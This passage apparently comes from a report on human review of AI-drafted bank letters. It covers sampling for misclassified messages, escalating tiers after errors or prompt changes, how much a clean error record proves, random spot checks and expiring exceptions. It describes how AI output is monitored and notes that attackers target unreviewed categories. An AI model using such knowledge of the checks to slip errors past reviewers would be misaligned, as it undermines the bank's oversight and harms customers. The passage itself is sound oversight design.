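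To find misfiled messages, the bank has to look where they are most likely to be, such as in replies to customers who are behind on payments or have an open complaint, very short answers in long conversations, and messages on which the fixed rules and the language-model judge disagreed. If half of a day's five misfiled messages are among the 200 most suspicious, auditors who read those 200 will find two or three. The auditors should see the whole conversation and choose a tier before they see the classifier's choice. The bank should leave these results out of its estimate of the overall error rate because they would inflate it.

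### Moving a category between tiers

Moving a category to a higher tier should be quick and easy. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow or switch to manual operation. At the bank, a reviewer who sees the same wrong interest rate in three letters should be able to hold every letter that uses the template without asking a manager. If an automatic message has harmed a customer, all messages in that category should go to review until the bank knows the cause.

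A new model or prompt should have the same effect, because the bank's evidence about error rates comes from the old one. The bank should then restart its count of clean messages, as KingMed does after finding a faulty rule. Prompt changes are easy to miss, since an employee can rewrite a sentence without telling anyone. The writer's software should therefore attach the model's version and a hash of the prompt to every draft. If either changes, the release service can automatically put any category that the bank had relaxed back under review.

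Moving outputs to a lower tier should require a long clean record and the agreement of someone whose job doesn't depend on the length of the queue. AWS advises organisations to look for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjust their tier thresholds in response. This is risky if it means moving outputs to a lower tier because reviewers are tired. Fatigue is a reason to hire more people or slow the drafting, but it doesn't make an error in a hardship letter less harmful. Outputs that legally require human approval can't be moved down at all.

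### How much a clean record proves

There is a good case for relaxing approval where reviewers hardly ever find errors. If 200 of the 500 top-tier letters belonged to categories that had proved reliable, reviewers could spend the same 100 hours on the other 300, at 20 minutes each. They would also come across errors more often, which might help them stay alert. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of treating an agent like an apprentice, who earns trust over time instead of passing a single test in advance. They add that an AI can't be punished or held accountable as an apprentice can.

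A clean record takes longer to build when reviewers miss more errors. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 5,000 clean letters if reviewers catch 60% of errors, and about 10,000 if they catch 30%. Reaching 10,000 takes 20 working days for the whole top tier but 200 for a category of 50 letters a day, and the model will probably have changed by then. Some errors are also discovered only when a customer complains months later.

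Rare, severe errors may never appear in the record. If one letter in 20,000 contains a $10 million error, there is an 86% chance that the same reviewers will find no such error in 10,000 letters. A record from a quiet period is also weak evidence about deliberate attacks, and attackers have more reason to target a category once nobody reviews it.

The bank should therefore relax human review because of a clean record only where it can limit the worst plausible error. A $25 refund to the account that paid the fee is a good candidate, but a final reply to a complaint is a poor one because a single wrong sentence can cause a customer to lose a legal claim.

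The bank can also relax approval without ending it, for example by reviewing a random tenth of the letters. In a category of 500 letters a day, that means 50 reviews. If a faulty update put errors in one letter in five, reviewers who caught 30% of errors would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one within a day. By then, about 90 wrong letters would have gone out unread. The bank could prevent most of this by holding the other letters until reviewers had finished the day's sample. Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving some decisions for people, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the system's work.

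AWS recommends that standing approvals be narrow and revocable, and that higher-risk ones be either forbidden or reconfirmed at set intervals. The bank could likewise give every relaxed category an expiry date. After three months, the category would return to full review unless someone presented new evidence and renewed the exception. A forgotten exception would then lead the bank to review too many letters for a while rather than too few.
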